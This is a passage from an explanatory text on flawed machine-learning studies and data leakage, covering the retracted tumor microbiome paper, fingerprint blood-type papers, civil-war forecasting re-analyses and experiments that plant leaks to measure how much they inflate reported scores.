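The added 0.5 avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it makes the value for a count of zero depend on the sample's total number of counted reads. An organism with no reads gets $y \approx 2.3$ in a sample with 100,000 counted reads and $y = -1$ in one with a million. If samples of one cancer tend to have fewer counted reads than samples of another, a model can separate the two cancers using an organism that is in neither.

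A second program then adjusted the values for differences between batches. Gihawi and colleagues found that the finished data contained an artificial signature for each tumor type, even in the values for microbes with no reads, and the models had learned these signatures.

This error resembles preprocessing the data before the split, but moving the voom step inside the cross-validation would not have fixed it. Voom's formula uses only a sample's own counts, so a test sample gets the same value whichever samples are in the training set.

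Aaron Thomason gave a more specific explanation for the shrimp virus in a comment under the Retraction Watch article. Thomason re-ran the team's published code and found that it marked 191 genomes for removal because they had too few reads to be informative. The team's released processed file still contained 58 of them, including Hepandensovirus. When Thomason removed all 191 and repeated the transformation, the result matched a plot in the original paper, whereas the released file did not. This suggests that the team's own filter would have removed the virus if the file had been built correctly. This is one person's comment, but Thomason posted the scripts so that others can check it.

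#### The defence and the retraction

Knight's group replied in February 2024 with *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, in *Oncogene*. The group reported that only about 1% of the genomes in its original database had human contamination. Within single batches, models trained on the raw counts did as well as models trained on the transformed ones, which the group took as evidence that the transformation had not created the signal. After cleaning the database, removing human reads more thoroughly, and repeating the analysis with Gihawi's procedure, the group still found microbial patterns specific to each type of cancer.

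The 1% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because many human reads can be matched to a few contaminated genomes. The comparison within batches is a better argument against the second error, but it doesn't address the first, since the raw counts also include the misidentified human reads. The repeat analysis on cleaned data is the strongest part of the defence, but even there, a difference between cancers may not come from the tumors. Bacteria also get into samples in hospitals and laboratories, so if different centres supplied different cancers, a model could be distinguishing the centres rather than the cancers.

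*Nature*'s editors sent both sides' arguments to expert reviewers and retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, after other papers had cited it 610 times. Gihawi and colleagues had called the classifiers entirely wrong, but the retraction notice said only that some of the findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction, four months after defending the conclusions.

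Gihawi and colleagues counted more than a dozen studies that had already built on the data. One was *Predicting cancer prognosis and drug response from the tumor microbiome* (2022), in which Leandro Hermida and colleagues used Poore's microbial data to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. They found that the microbes predicted survival less well than the activity of the tumor's own genes did, but predicted drug response about as well. Hermida's team made its predictions within one cancer type at a time, so a signature shared by everyone with that cancer could not distinguish one patient from another. The misidentified human reads remain a problem, because they could vary from patient to patient and carry information about the tumor while labeled as bacterial. Careful evaluation could not have revealed this, because the fault was in the table the team started from.

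### Blood types from fingerprints

Since 2023, researchers have published more than a dozen papers on models that identify a person's blood type from a fingerprint. The papers presented the method as a painless alternative to a blood test. Some reported accuracies above 90%, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026, *AI靠指紋測血型研究爆疑雲 逾10篇論文原始資料竟無血型紀錄*).

Lars Kooijman of Monash University and Stephanie Summersby of the University of New South Wales traced the fingerprint images used in studies that claimed to predict blood type. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that the studies drew on several collections on Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload data. The prints in all these collections appear to come from a single older one, the Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset. It contains 6,000 prints from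 600 people but no blood types, so somebody evidently added those later.

Kooijman and Summersby want journals to retract the papers. *AI Studies Claiming Fingerprints Reveal Blood Type Used Bad Data* (Phelan, 2026) reports that Sanivarapu Prasanth Vaidya, a lead author of one of the papers, acknowledged using one of the Kaggle collections and said the team had done so "in good faith". Elsevier, which published that paper, has opened an investigation, and the engineering society IEEE is evaluating several conference papers. The Kaggle page that hosted Vaidya's data now shows an error message.

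The high accuracies still need an explanation. If somebody had assigned the blood types to the prints at random, a fair test would give an accuracy close to the share of the most common type, so a score above 90% means that something connected the images to the labels. The test set may have contained near-copies of training images, or whoever assembled the collection may have processed the images for each blood type slightly differently. In the second case, the split could be clean and the accuracy correct, but the model would have learned to recognize the processing. A run on shuffled labels would not detect this, just as it does not detect illegitimate predictors.

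The critique concerns only the data, so fingerprints could still carry information about blood type. Phelan cites a 2024 study in which physiologists at a medical college in Gujarat, India, took fingerprints and blood from 224 people and found no relation between fingerprint pattern and blood type. That study can't rule out some finer detail that only a neural network would pick up, but once the data are discounted, the Kaggle-based papers give no reason to expect one.

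### A brain-wave dataset without brain waves

Three papers by the same two authors tested models that detect deception from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They used data from a study on detecting concealed information, published in 2025 by the psychologist Lianne Wolsink and her co-authors. Wolsink, who noticed on Google Scholar that the study's data page had been cited, explains in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (2026) that her team measured skin conductance and breathing and recorded no brain activity.

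Wolsink has no experience in machine learning and at first assumed she had misunderstood the papers, but she could see the problem without following the models. The papers described EEG channels that didn't exist and treated skin conductance and breathing, the two outcomes, as experimental conditions. They also used a second dataset, so her complaint does not cover all their results.

She and her co-authors posted their objections on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and wrote to the journal that had published two of the papers and to the preprint server that hosted the third. The journal's editor replied within an hour and asked the authors for an explanation. Within three days the editorial board decided to retract both papers, and the preprint is no longer on the server. The board probably acted so quickly partly because the question was simple. An editor needs experts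 to decide whether a microbial signature still holds when the database changes, but here the person who had collected the data could state exactly what was in them.

### Stroke and diabetes data of unknown origin

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, was looking for data to build medical prediction models when he came across Kaggle's many health datasets. He could find no information about where they came from. His inquiry led to *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026), which appeared online in *BMC Medicine* in June.

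The team checked two popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, against nine items on data origin in TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting medical prediction models. The items cover details such as when, where, why and how the data were collected. QUT (2026) reported in a July statement that the datasets scored 0 out of 9. The data also looked unnatural. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reported that the datasets contained thousands of duplicate patients and very few missing values, whereas real hospital records are full of gaps.

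Gibson and colleagues found 125 published prediction models built on the two datasets, and evidence that three had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that the papers came from 32 countries and that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Researchers had turned 11 of the models into computer or phone tools, and two stroke calculators were still online.

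Some of the papers named a source for the stroke data, but their accounts conflicted. Two credited clinics in Bangladesh, one credited clinical volunteers, and another credited the electronic health records of the consulting firm McKinsey. When Gibson and his supervisor, Adrian Barnett, raised their doubts on PubPeer, one author defended the stroke data by listing 25 other articles that had used them. That number is not evidence of where the data came from, because each article could have relied on the others.

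The evidence here is weaker than in the fingerprint case. Kooijman and Summersby found the original collection and could see that it had no blood types, whereas nobody has found the origin of the stroke and diabetes data. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the authenticity of the data can't be verified, so some of the records may describe real patients. If the records are synthetic, their creator probably generated the outcomes from the predictors by some rule, such as that the risk of stroke rises with age. A model would then learn that rule, and it could get a high and correctly calculated AUC on held-out cases without learning anything about actual strokes beyond what the creator believed.

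Journals have handled the papers individually. *Scientific Reports* had retracted three by May because the authors could not establish the data's source or accuracy, and QUT counted seven retractions by July. Other publishers were still investigating. Kaggle left the two datasets up. It told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on its site but are meant for developing and comparing methods, not as primary evidence for medical research.

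Gibson and Barnett also found a *Scientific Reports* paper on detecting strokes from photographs of faces. Its images included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, along with many people who had Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. The journal added a warning to the paper. Kaggle left the photographs up despite the lack of confirmed diagnoses and eventually removed them over intellectual property, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

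### Why the source is the only test

Studies like these would pass most of the checks that expose a flawed evaluation. The AUC of 0.943 in the European breast cancer trial was calculated correctly, but from predictions that nobody could rebuild. Nested cross-validation would not have exposed the artificial signatures in Poore's data, because the test samples had the same signatures as the training samples. At Duke, testing on new data did not help either, because the team's "independent" validation sets also contained altered outcomes.

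The people who found the faults all compared the data with something outside the paper, such as the leukemia study's own labels, the raw tumor sequences or the original fingerprint collection. This can take minutes for somebody who collected the data and years for anyone else. The Duke file had lost its column labels, so Baggerly and Coombes had to identify the columns by matching thousands of numbers. In response, their group began keeping the names of genes and samples attached to the measurements throughout an analysis, writing "sensitive" and "resistant" instead of 0 and 1, and issuing reports that anyone could re-run from the raw files. A reader can then trace a suspicious label back to the patient.

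## Groups of papers re-run together

The teams that re-ran the brain-scan and earthquake studies chose them because something looked wrong. Reanalysts can avoid much of this selection by setting a rule in advance, such as "every paper that predicts civil war and shares its code", and checking every paper that meets it. Readers can then also see which kinds of claims tend to have the flaws.

### Twelve papers on civil war

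Kapoor and Narayanan applied such a rule to civil war, where several political scientists had begun to report near-perfect predictions. They searched an academic database for papers from January 2016 to May 2021 with "civil", "war" and a word such as "forecast" in the title or abstract. They then added the papers cited in a recent review of the field, for a total of 124. Fifteen of these focused on predicting civil war and scored their models on separate test cases, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data.

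Kapoor and Narayanan checked the text and code of all 12 papers and found errors in four, all from leading political science journals. They corrected each error and re-ran the analysis, keeping everything else as close to the original as they could. Only these four of the 12 papers had claimed that complex models beat logistic regression at predicting civil war.

If the four errors had fallen at random among the 12 papers, they would have affected exactly those four about one time in 495. Those odds overstate the evidence, because three of the four papers got their error from the same data file, so there were only two separate mistakes. Still, the match is what one would expect if the errors had produced the claims.

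#### The first paper and its critics

*Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016) argued that the usual statistical models miss most outbreaks of war and that a random forest does much better. The data had one row per country per year, 7,140 in all, and a civil war began in about 1.6% of them. In cross-validation the random forest had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.77, 0.80 and 0.82 for three well-known logistic regressions from earlier research.

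The journal, *Political Analysis*, soon received two independent critiques. One was Wang (2018), a comment with the same title as the original, *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*. Wang noticed that the article reported an AUC of 0.91 for the random forest but printed a curve with an area of 0.97. The printed curve came from a model trained on all the data, including the cases it was predicting. When Wang redrew the curves with cross-validated predictions, every model did worse, and the random forest's performance fell the most. The forest's average predicted risk of war was also 33.6%, about 20 times the true rate, an error the AUC doesn't measure.

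Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, raised a more serious objection. They argued that the original authors had tuned the forest and then reported its performance on its own training data. When they applied the same procedure to 2,000 made-up cases with 90 predictors unrelated to the outcome, it gave scores far above chance. They then trained the forest on the civil war data up to 1989 and tested it on the years from 1990 to 2000. They measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like average precision, drops when a model raises many false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.016 on these data. The forest scored 0.43 on its training data but 0.07 on the later years.

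They also examined a second test in the 2016 article, meant to show that the forest could predict wars after 2000. The posted code drew 737 predictions at random from those the forest had made for its training data and attached them to the new cases, so comparing them with real wars was meaningless.

#### The reply

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, admitted that the figures were wrong, as Wang had said. They also admitted that a team member had posted the wrong code and data for the test on later years and had since lost parts of the originals. The team rebuilt the data and code and got results very similar to the published ones. They could not match them exactly because both the random forest and the method for filling in missing values involve chance.

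The team stood by its conclusion that random forests predict civil war much better than logistic regression. It pointed out that the forest still won by a wide margin in Wang's corrected analysis, and that Colaresi and Mahmood had reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 paper. It also objected to Neunhoeffer and Sternberg's choice of 1989 as the dividing line, because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars worldwide.

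Wang's paper and Colaresi and Mahmood's paper both used the data file that Muchlinski and colleagues had released, so a fault in that file would affect all three papers. The supporting evidence looked strong at the time, because one of the critics had confirmed the main result and another team had found the same thing. Wang had gone further than the original article, reporting that two other tree-based methods, AdaBoost and gradient boosting, reached an AUC of 0.94.

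In the editorial *Adventures in Replication*, Gill (2018), the journal's editor-in-chief, reported that its staff had re-run the 2016 analysis in-house without discovering the errors, and concluded that such a check can be insufficient. The reply made a related point, that a "substantively erroneous or even fraudulent paper can replicate perfectly". Kapoor and Narayanan found a leak in the team's revised code that had also been in the original code and that neither critique had mentioned.

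#### Missing values filled in from the outcome

The civil war data are missing many statistics for particular countries and years. Muchlinski and colleagues filled these gaps by imputation, using a program that estimates each missing value from the other information in the table. They ran it on the training and test cases together and included the outcome in that information. The filled-in values therefore contained information about the outcome, as in the earlier example of gaps in patients' records.

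The problem was worst in the test on later years. That test covered 896 rows with 19 outbreaks of war, and more than 95% of its values were missing, which the article did not report. Of the 90 predictors, 70 had no recorded value in any test row. The program had therefore filled in almost the entire test set, with access to the outcomes.

Kapoor and Narayanan illustrated the process with the random forest's most important predictor, agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy. In the original data, its values for war years and peaceful years overlapped heavily. The values the program filled in for the two groups did not overlap, and those for peaceful years fell within a narrow band.

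That band also explains why the leak favored complex models. A random forest can learn that a value between two limits means peace, but logistic regression cannot, because it gives each predictor a single weight.

Kapoor and Narayanan also ran a simulation with 1,000 war cases, 1,000 peace cases and a single predictor that averaged one standard deviation higher in the war cases. They deleted a growing share of its values, filled the gaps with the same program and measured a random forest's accuracy on a test set. It is easy to work out what a fair result would be. With nothing missing, the best possible rule gets about 69% right. With 95% of the values missing, it can only guess on those cases, so its accuracy is at most

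$$0.05 \times 0.69 + 0.95 \times 0.50 \approx 0.51$$

In the simulation, the forest's apparent accuracy rose as more values went missing, even though the data contained less real information.

Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the original study with a different program, which could learn from the training cases alone how to fill in missing values in the test cases. The random forest's AUC dropped from 0.95 in their re-run of the team's code to 0.64, and the best of the three logistic regressions now scored 0.68. With 19 outbreaks of war, the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 is too small to show which model is better.

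The leak may not be the only cause of the drop, because the second program may fill gaps less well than the first. Kapoor and Narayanan could not use the original program on the test cases alone, because it needs at least some recorded values for every predictor. In the Princeton University preprint, they also warn that a test set with 95% of its values missing is still not a good one after the leak is corrected. The score of 0.64 is therefore a poor guide to how well random forests predict war, but it does show that the original test did not support the claim.

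#### Two papers that inherited the file

The other two papers provide a better test, because only 17.4% of the values in their data were missing. Colaresi and Mahmood trained their model on the years before 1988 and tested it on the later years, as a forecasting study should. But the gaps had already been filled across all the years before they got the data, so their split could not keep the training and test data separate. Agricultural exports, for example, had no recorded value in 54% of the test rows.

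Kapoor and Narayanan took the original dataset, which still had its missing values, and filled them in separately for the training and test cases. The score of Colaresi and Mahmood's random forest fell from 0.91 to 0.75, while that of the logistic regression it had outperformed rose from 0.77 to 0.79. This also weakens Muchlinski and colleagues' objection to splitting the data around 1989. They had cited Colaresi and Mahmood's success with that split as evidence that random forests could still predict well with it, but that success came from the leak.

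Wang's comment had corrected one error in the 2016 article while carrying over another. AdaBoost had scored 0.94 against 0.80 for the best logistic regression, a gap of 0.14. After Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps separately in each round of cross-validation, AdaBoost scored 0.82 and logistic regression 0.81. When they trained on the years before 1988 and tested on the rest, the order reversed:

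| Model | Published AUC | Repaired, cross-validation | Repaired, later years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| AdaBoost | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The repair hardly changed the scores of these two logistic regressions, but it lowered the score of every complex model by 0.12 or more. The last column is the fairest test of whether a model can forecast wars, because it keeps the years in order.

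Even the repaired scores may be too high. The program that fills in missing data needs the outcomes to run, so Kapoor and Narayanan's separate run on the test cases still used the test outcomes. They also call the results for these two papers a possible upper bound, but for a different reason. A real forecaster may have to handle countries one at a time and could not fill the gaps in a whole batch together. Any remaining leak would probably help the complex models most, so removing it would be unlikely to restore their lost advantage.

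The shared file also listed 777 rows as peaceful, although the original dataset did not record whether a war began in them. The code that produced the released file is not public, and the program needs a recorded outcome in every row, so Kapoor and Narayanan could not tell how those labels got there. Checking Wang's or Colaresi and Mahmood's own code would not have revealed this problem or the leak, because both were already in the file when those researchers received it.

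#### Predictors that recorded the war

Aaron Kaufman and colleagues made the fourth claim in a 2019 paper that was mainly about forecasting Supreme Court rulings. As an extra example, they predicted whether a country would be at war in a given year, and reported 99.0% accuracy for AdaBoost and 98.7% for logistic regression, a difference of about 20 rows out of 6,610.

Their predictors included other measures of the outcome. The dataset held several research teams' lists of civil wars, so separate columns gave the number of wars in progress according to different teams. Another column gave the length of the war and was blank unless one had started. Kapoor and Narayanan removed these columns. Population, income and type of government can legitimately help to predict a war, but a war also changes them, so Kapoor and Narayanan used the previous year's values for these.

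AdaBoost's accuracy fell to 97.4% and logistic regression's to 97.2%. Kaufman and colleagues had compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. Wars usually last more than a year, so a better rule is to predict whatever happened the year before. That rule is right 97.5% of the time, and no corrected model beat it.

One of the paper's other flaws had lowered a score. Kaufman and colleagues also tested the lasso, a version of logistic regression that drops weak predictors by setting their weights to zero. Their setup dropped every predictor, so the model always predicted peace and got 86.1%. With a standard setup, it got 97.5%, level with the rule based on the previous year. A re-run that checked only for inflated scores would have missed this flaw and left the simple method looking worse than it was.

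Kapoor and Narayanan also tested three other choices: replacing missing values with zeros, setting the cutoff between war and peace in an unusual way, and using cross-validation on yearly data. Changing any of these did not change the conclusion. Because they varied each choice separately, it is clear that the columns recording the war made the difference.

#### The four papers after correction

The table gives the best complex model and the best ordinary logistic regression in each paper. The scores are AUCs, except in the last row, which is accuracy.

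| Paper | Complex model, published | Logistic regression, published | Complex model, repaired | Logistic regression, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (later years) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

Civil war remains fairly predictable after the errors are corrected. A logistic regression published in 2006 has an AUC of about 0.80 on later years. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that their findings call into question the use of machine learning in this field, but the evidence shows only that these models did no better than older ones on these data. A complex model might still do better with richer data, such as monthly news reports, and the four papers don't show whether it would.

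Muchlinski and colleagues' reply to the 2018 critiques doesn't address the leak, which Kapoor and Narayanan found later. The reply's defense that other studies had confirmed the result no longer holds, because both studies it cited lose the effect when missing values are filled in properly.

#### Eleven outbreaks of war

The other eight papers did not have these errors, but some made comparisons that their data could not support. Blair and Sambanis (2020) argued that a model built on theories of how conflicts escalate predicts civil war better than models built without such theory. Their test set had 15,744 rows and only 11 outbreaks of war. Moving one of those 11 from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom would lower its AUC by 0.09, three times its reported advantage of 0.03 over one of its rivals.

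The theory-based model's AUC had a wide interval, 0.66 to 0.95, almost identical to those of its four rivals, such as 0.65 to 0.95 and 0.63 to 0.95. In forecasts six months ahead, its interval was 0.64 to 0.93 and one rival's was 0.68 to 0.93. The theory-based model had no significant advantage at six months either, even though Kapoor and Narayanan did not make the test stricter to account for multiple comparisons.

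Blair and Sambanis also calculated the AUC from a smoothed curve. With 11 positives, the unsmoothed curve rises in at most 11 steps. Smoothing rounds it off by assuming that the model's scores follow a bell-shaped distribution in both war and peace. *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* (Beger, Morgan and Ward, 2021) criticized the paper and, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, showed that using the unsmoothed curve completely changed the results. Blair and Sambanis discussed this in a published rebuttal. The dispute is about whether theory helps to predict wars, and 11 outbreaks are too few to decide it.

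Studies in this field often have few wars in their data. Among the 12 papers, three others had test sets with 15, 19 and 29 positives. Kapoor and Narayanan can correct a leak by re-running the code, but they cannot increase the number of wars in the data.

### Premature birth from uterine recordings

A similar problem arose in medicine with a public dataset of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, taken from pregnant women through electrodes on the abdomen. Of these, 38 come from pregnancies that ended early. Many teams have used the recordings to predict premature birth, and many reported near-perfect scores.

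Vandewiele and colleagues at Ghent University examined 24 studies of this dataset. According to Princeton University's running list of such reviews, 21 of the 24 had pitfalls, including selecting predictors on all the data and using test cases that depended on the training cases. The Ghent team rebuilt models from 11 of the studies and put the suspected flaw back in to measure the effect of over-sampling before splitting the data into training and test sets.

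Here the numbers show how severe that flaw can be. Balancing 38 premature births against 262 others requires 224 synthetic cases. If the software makes each one by blending two real premature births, a real case contributes on average to

$$\frac{224 \times 2}{38} \approx 12$$

synthetic ones. Suppose the researcher over-samples first and then runs five-fold cross-validation. When a real premature birth is in the test group, about nine of the 12 synthetic cases made from it are in the training set. The synthetic cases in the test group are also easy to recognize, because 96% of them have at least one of their two real sources in the training set. A model can then score well by learning which small regions of the data contain blended cases, even if the recordings carry no information about birth.

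The Ghent team demonstrated this with random data, in which the predictors had no real link to the outcome. Over-sampling before the split gave an AUC of 0.95, while splitting first and over-sampling only the training cases gave 0.48, about the same as guessing.

With the real recordings, the rebuilt models came near the published scores only when they contained the flaw. When the team split the data first, the AUCs ranged from about 0.47 to 0.62. One such match could be a coincidence, but that is much less plausible across 11 studies that used different predictors and models.

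The repaired scores give little sign that any of the methods works. With 38 positives among 300 cases, the AUC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{300 + 1}{12 \times 38 \times 262}} \approx 0.05$$

so most random rankings score between 0.40 and 0.60. One method of the 11 reaching 0.62 is not surprising, since the best of 11 independent random rankings would average about 0.58. The recordings could still contain a weak signal. If a method's true AUC were 0.60, a dataset of this size would often fail to distinguish it from guessing, so the question needs many more premature births.

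Near-perfect published scores also put pressure on later researchers. Someone who evaluated the same recordings correctly would have got an AUC of about 0.6, compared with published results close to 1, and would probably have assumed that the new method was at fault. This may help explain why the flaw lasted through so many papers, though the reanalysis did not test it.

### Deaths in intensive care

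Researchers can also study different patients even when they use the same database. In *Reproducibility in critical care* (2017), Johnson, Pollard and Mark examined 28 studies, containing 38 experiments, that predicted deaths in intensive care from MIMIC, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital. They tried to rebuild each group of patients from the article's description. In half of the experiments, their group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest discrepancy was 11,767 patients.

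This matters because an AUC depends on who is in the test set. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 very ill patients, of whom 100 die, and its AUC is 0.75. Another team uses the same model but also includes 900 patients recovering from routine surgery, who all survive and whom the model ranks below everyone who died. The AUC is now

$$\frac{0.75 \times 900 + 1 \times 900}{1{,}800} \approx 0.88$$

although the model is no better at telling which of the very ill patients will die. A reader who saw 0.75 in one article and 0.88 in another would think the second team had made real progress.

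Johnson and his co-authors dealt with this by running logistic regression and gradient boosting, with a simple set of predictors, on every group of patients they had rebuilt. They could then compare each published score with a simple model's score on roughly the same patients, though the rebuilt groups often differed from the originals. Their reanalysis did not set out to find leaks. A study whose patients they could not match may have been sound, but nobody can tell how much of its score came from the model and how much from the choice of patients.

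### Shared errors and the papers left out

In both the civil war papers and the uterine recordings, errors spread from one paper to the next. Three teams used the same contaminated file, and many more over-sampled the same small dataset at the wrong point. Agreement between papers was therefore weak evidence that a result was right, because ten papers that depend on the same file or the same faulty method are closer to one result than to ten. Muchlinski and colleagues reasonably took two later studies as confirmation, as most readers would.

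In the corrected results, flexible models also lost most or all of their advantage over simple ones, and there were so few positive cases that small differences between methods meant little. This gives some reason to doubt a large reported gap between a complex model and a simple one on a few hundred or a few thousand cases, at least until someone has checked the code.

Even researchers who reanalyse every eligible paper still choose which field or dataset to examine. Kapoor and Narayanan chose civil war because researchers believed that complex models far outperformed older ones there, and the Ghent team chose a dataset with suspiciously good scores. The Ghent team also rebuilt only the 11 of its 24 studies in which it suspected over-sampling before the split, so the repaired scores are weak evidence about the other 13.

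Kapoor and Narayanan could not check three of the 15 eligible papers because their code or data were incomplete. The share of papers with errors was therefore between 27% (4 of 15, if all three were sound) and 47% (7 of 15, if all three were flawed). This range is fairly narrow because political scientists share their materials unusually often. In the Center for Open Science's checks of social and behavioral science, data were available for only 24% of papers, so a similar calculation would leave the true share almost unknown.

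Papers whose files are not public may be worse, but the civil war papers show that openness also affects which errors are found. Three of the four flawed papers appeared in *Political Analysis*, which had pioneered checks of authors' code and data among political science journals. Their errors became public because anyone could download the files, and critics did so within about a year of the first paper. A journal that doesn't require authors to share code or data may have no known errors of this kind because nobody has been able to check.

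## Planted errors and surveys of the literature

A re-run shows only how an error affected one paper. To measure how much the same error usually adds to a score, researchers run a sound analysis, plant the error in it, run it again, and compare the scores. To measure how common the error is, they read many papers in a field and count those that contain it.

### Five leaks in brain-scan models

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, planted five kinds of leakage in models that make predictions about children and young adults from brain scans. They used four datasets with between 424 and 7,969 people each. The predictors were 35,778 measurements per person, each showing how closely activity in a pair of 268 brain regions rises and falls together. In each round of five-fold cross-validation,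 the analysis without leakage kept 5% of these predictors, chosen using only the training groups.

The models predicted age, the score on a pattern-reasoning test, and the severity of attention problems. Rosenblatt and colleagues picked these outcomes because some are much easier to predict than others. They scored the models by the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The table shows the results for a dataset of up to 605 people. The top row gives the result of the sound analysis, and the other rows give the change that each leak caused.

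| | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound analysis | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Connections selected on everyone's data | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| 20% of people duplicated | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Relatives on both sides of the split | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Background variables removed using everyone's data | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

The fifth leak, correcting for differences between scanning sites with everyone's data, changed the correlation by at most 0.01.

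Selecting brain connections using all participants' data, including the test set, raised the correlation to 0.48 for a model of attention problems that otherwise had no predictive value. Nearly all of that score came from the leak, because brain scans contain almost no information about attention problems. The same error hardly affected the prediction of age, since scans contain a lot of information about age and a model finds the real pattern with or without a leak. Across the four datasets, this error added between 0.03 and 0.52 to the correlation, and duplicated participants added as much as 0.29.

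Splitting relatives between the training and test data had little effect, partly because 471 of the 605 people had no family member in the dataset. Rosenblatt and colleagues also tried the most extreme case they could, 563 pairs of twins from the largest dataset. Ignoring the pairs when splitting the data raised the correlation by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two outcomes. Using everyone's data to remove the effects of background variables lowered every score in the table, so fixing a leak can also raise a score.

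A leak can change what a model learns without changing its score much. When relatives appeared in both the training and test sets, the scores barely changed, but the models' weights for brain connections correlated at only 0.79 to 0.94 with those of the model without leakage. Selecting connections using everyone's data lowered the correlation to between 0.39 and 0.72. A study that uses the weights to identify important connections could therefore be wrong about them even if its score is about right.

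Rosenblatt and colleagues then repeated the experiment on samples of 100 to 400 people. With 100 people from the largest dataset, ignoring family ties changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. Taking the median of ten splits narrowed the range at 400 people to between −0.02 and +0.04, so much of the variation came from chance in how a single split divided the data.

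Averaging did not remove the selection error, which still added between 0.17 and 0.67 to the correlation in the same samples of 400 people. The full dataset of nearly 8,000 was the least affected of the four. With thousands of people, almost the same connections rank highest in every training group, so including the test group in the selection makes little difference.

### Leaks in ordinary tables of data

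Brain-scan datasets have far more predictors than people. Many other datasets have a few dozen columns and hundreds or thousands of rows, and the same kinds of error usually do less damage in them.

Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026), in *EasyClassifier*, imitated what they regard as common practice on ten public datasets from seven fields, including medicine, political science and psychology. They first set aside half of each dataset for testing. On the other half, they filled in missing values and scaled all the data before cross-validation, compared seven standard methods and reported the best method's cross-validation score. Over 30 runs, this score overstated the method's balanced accuracy on the test half by 2.9 percentage points on average. The largest overstatement, 9.9 points, was for predicting low birth weight in a dataset of 183 births.

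Most of the 2.9-point overstatement came from reporting the best-scoring method's own score. When Hassanat and Altarawneh did the preprocessing correctly but still reported that score, the overstatement was 2.5 points. Nested cross-validation reduced it to 0.7 points. On random labels, where the true accuracy is 50%, the best of the seven methods appeared to reach 55.6%.

The experiment used data from seven fields but included no published studies, so the 2.9 points are not an estimate of the average error in those fields' literature. The pair also used the benchmark to test their own software, which avoids both errors, though they have released the code and data.

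In a follow-up on forecasting, Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026), in *EasyResearch*, tested models on 15 time series, such as monthly numbers of airline passengers. They used the usual shuffled cross-validation, which mixes earlier and later values. Its error estimates were on average 19% smaller than the errors the chosen models made in the untouched final years. With only 15 series, the bias was not significantly different from that of a correct evaluation. On five artificial random walks, shuffled cross-validation chose a machine-learning model every time, and each one did worse than a forecast that repeated the last value.

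Roth's experiments on 2,047 datasets also point to choosing by score as a more serious error than careless scaling. Picking the best of ten model settings by their test-set scores raised the AUC by 0.040 on average and inflated it in 92% of the datasets. Part of the gain is real, because some settings are better than others, but Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of it in a dataset of typical size (about 1,900 rows). Roth also cut a group of larger datasets down to different sizes and measured the increase in AUC at each size:

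| Rows | Scaling on all the data | Choosing a model on the test set | Over-sampling before the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.005 | +0.115 | +0.247 |
| 200 | +0.002 | +0.068 | +0.177 |
| 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.048 | +0.079 |
| 2,000 | +0.001 | +0.053 | +0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | +0.039 | not reported |

Roth also develops software meant to prevent such errors. Roth has not yet released the raw results, so nobody else can check these averages in detail.

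*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* reports 600 paired runs on eight datasets, two of them artificial. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set raised the AUC by 0.015 on average, and selecting predictors on all the data raised it by 0.019. Scaling the data or filling gaps with the median made no measurable difference. The largest increase, 0.024, came from an error in target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the share of positives in it.

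Suppose a predictor is the share of patients in each postcode who have the diagnosis. If a researcher calculates that share on all the data, each test patient's own diagnosis becomes part of the predictor. That diagnosis makes up half of the value when a postcode has two patients and 2% when it has 50. In an experiment with a meaningless categorical variable, the AUC rose by 0.059 when each category had about two cases and by 0.006 when each had about 50.

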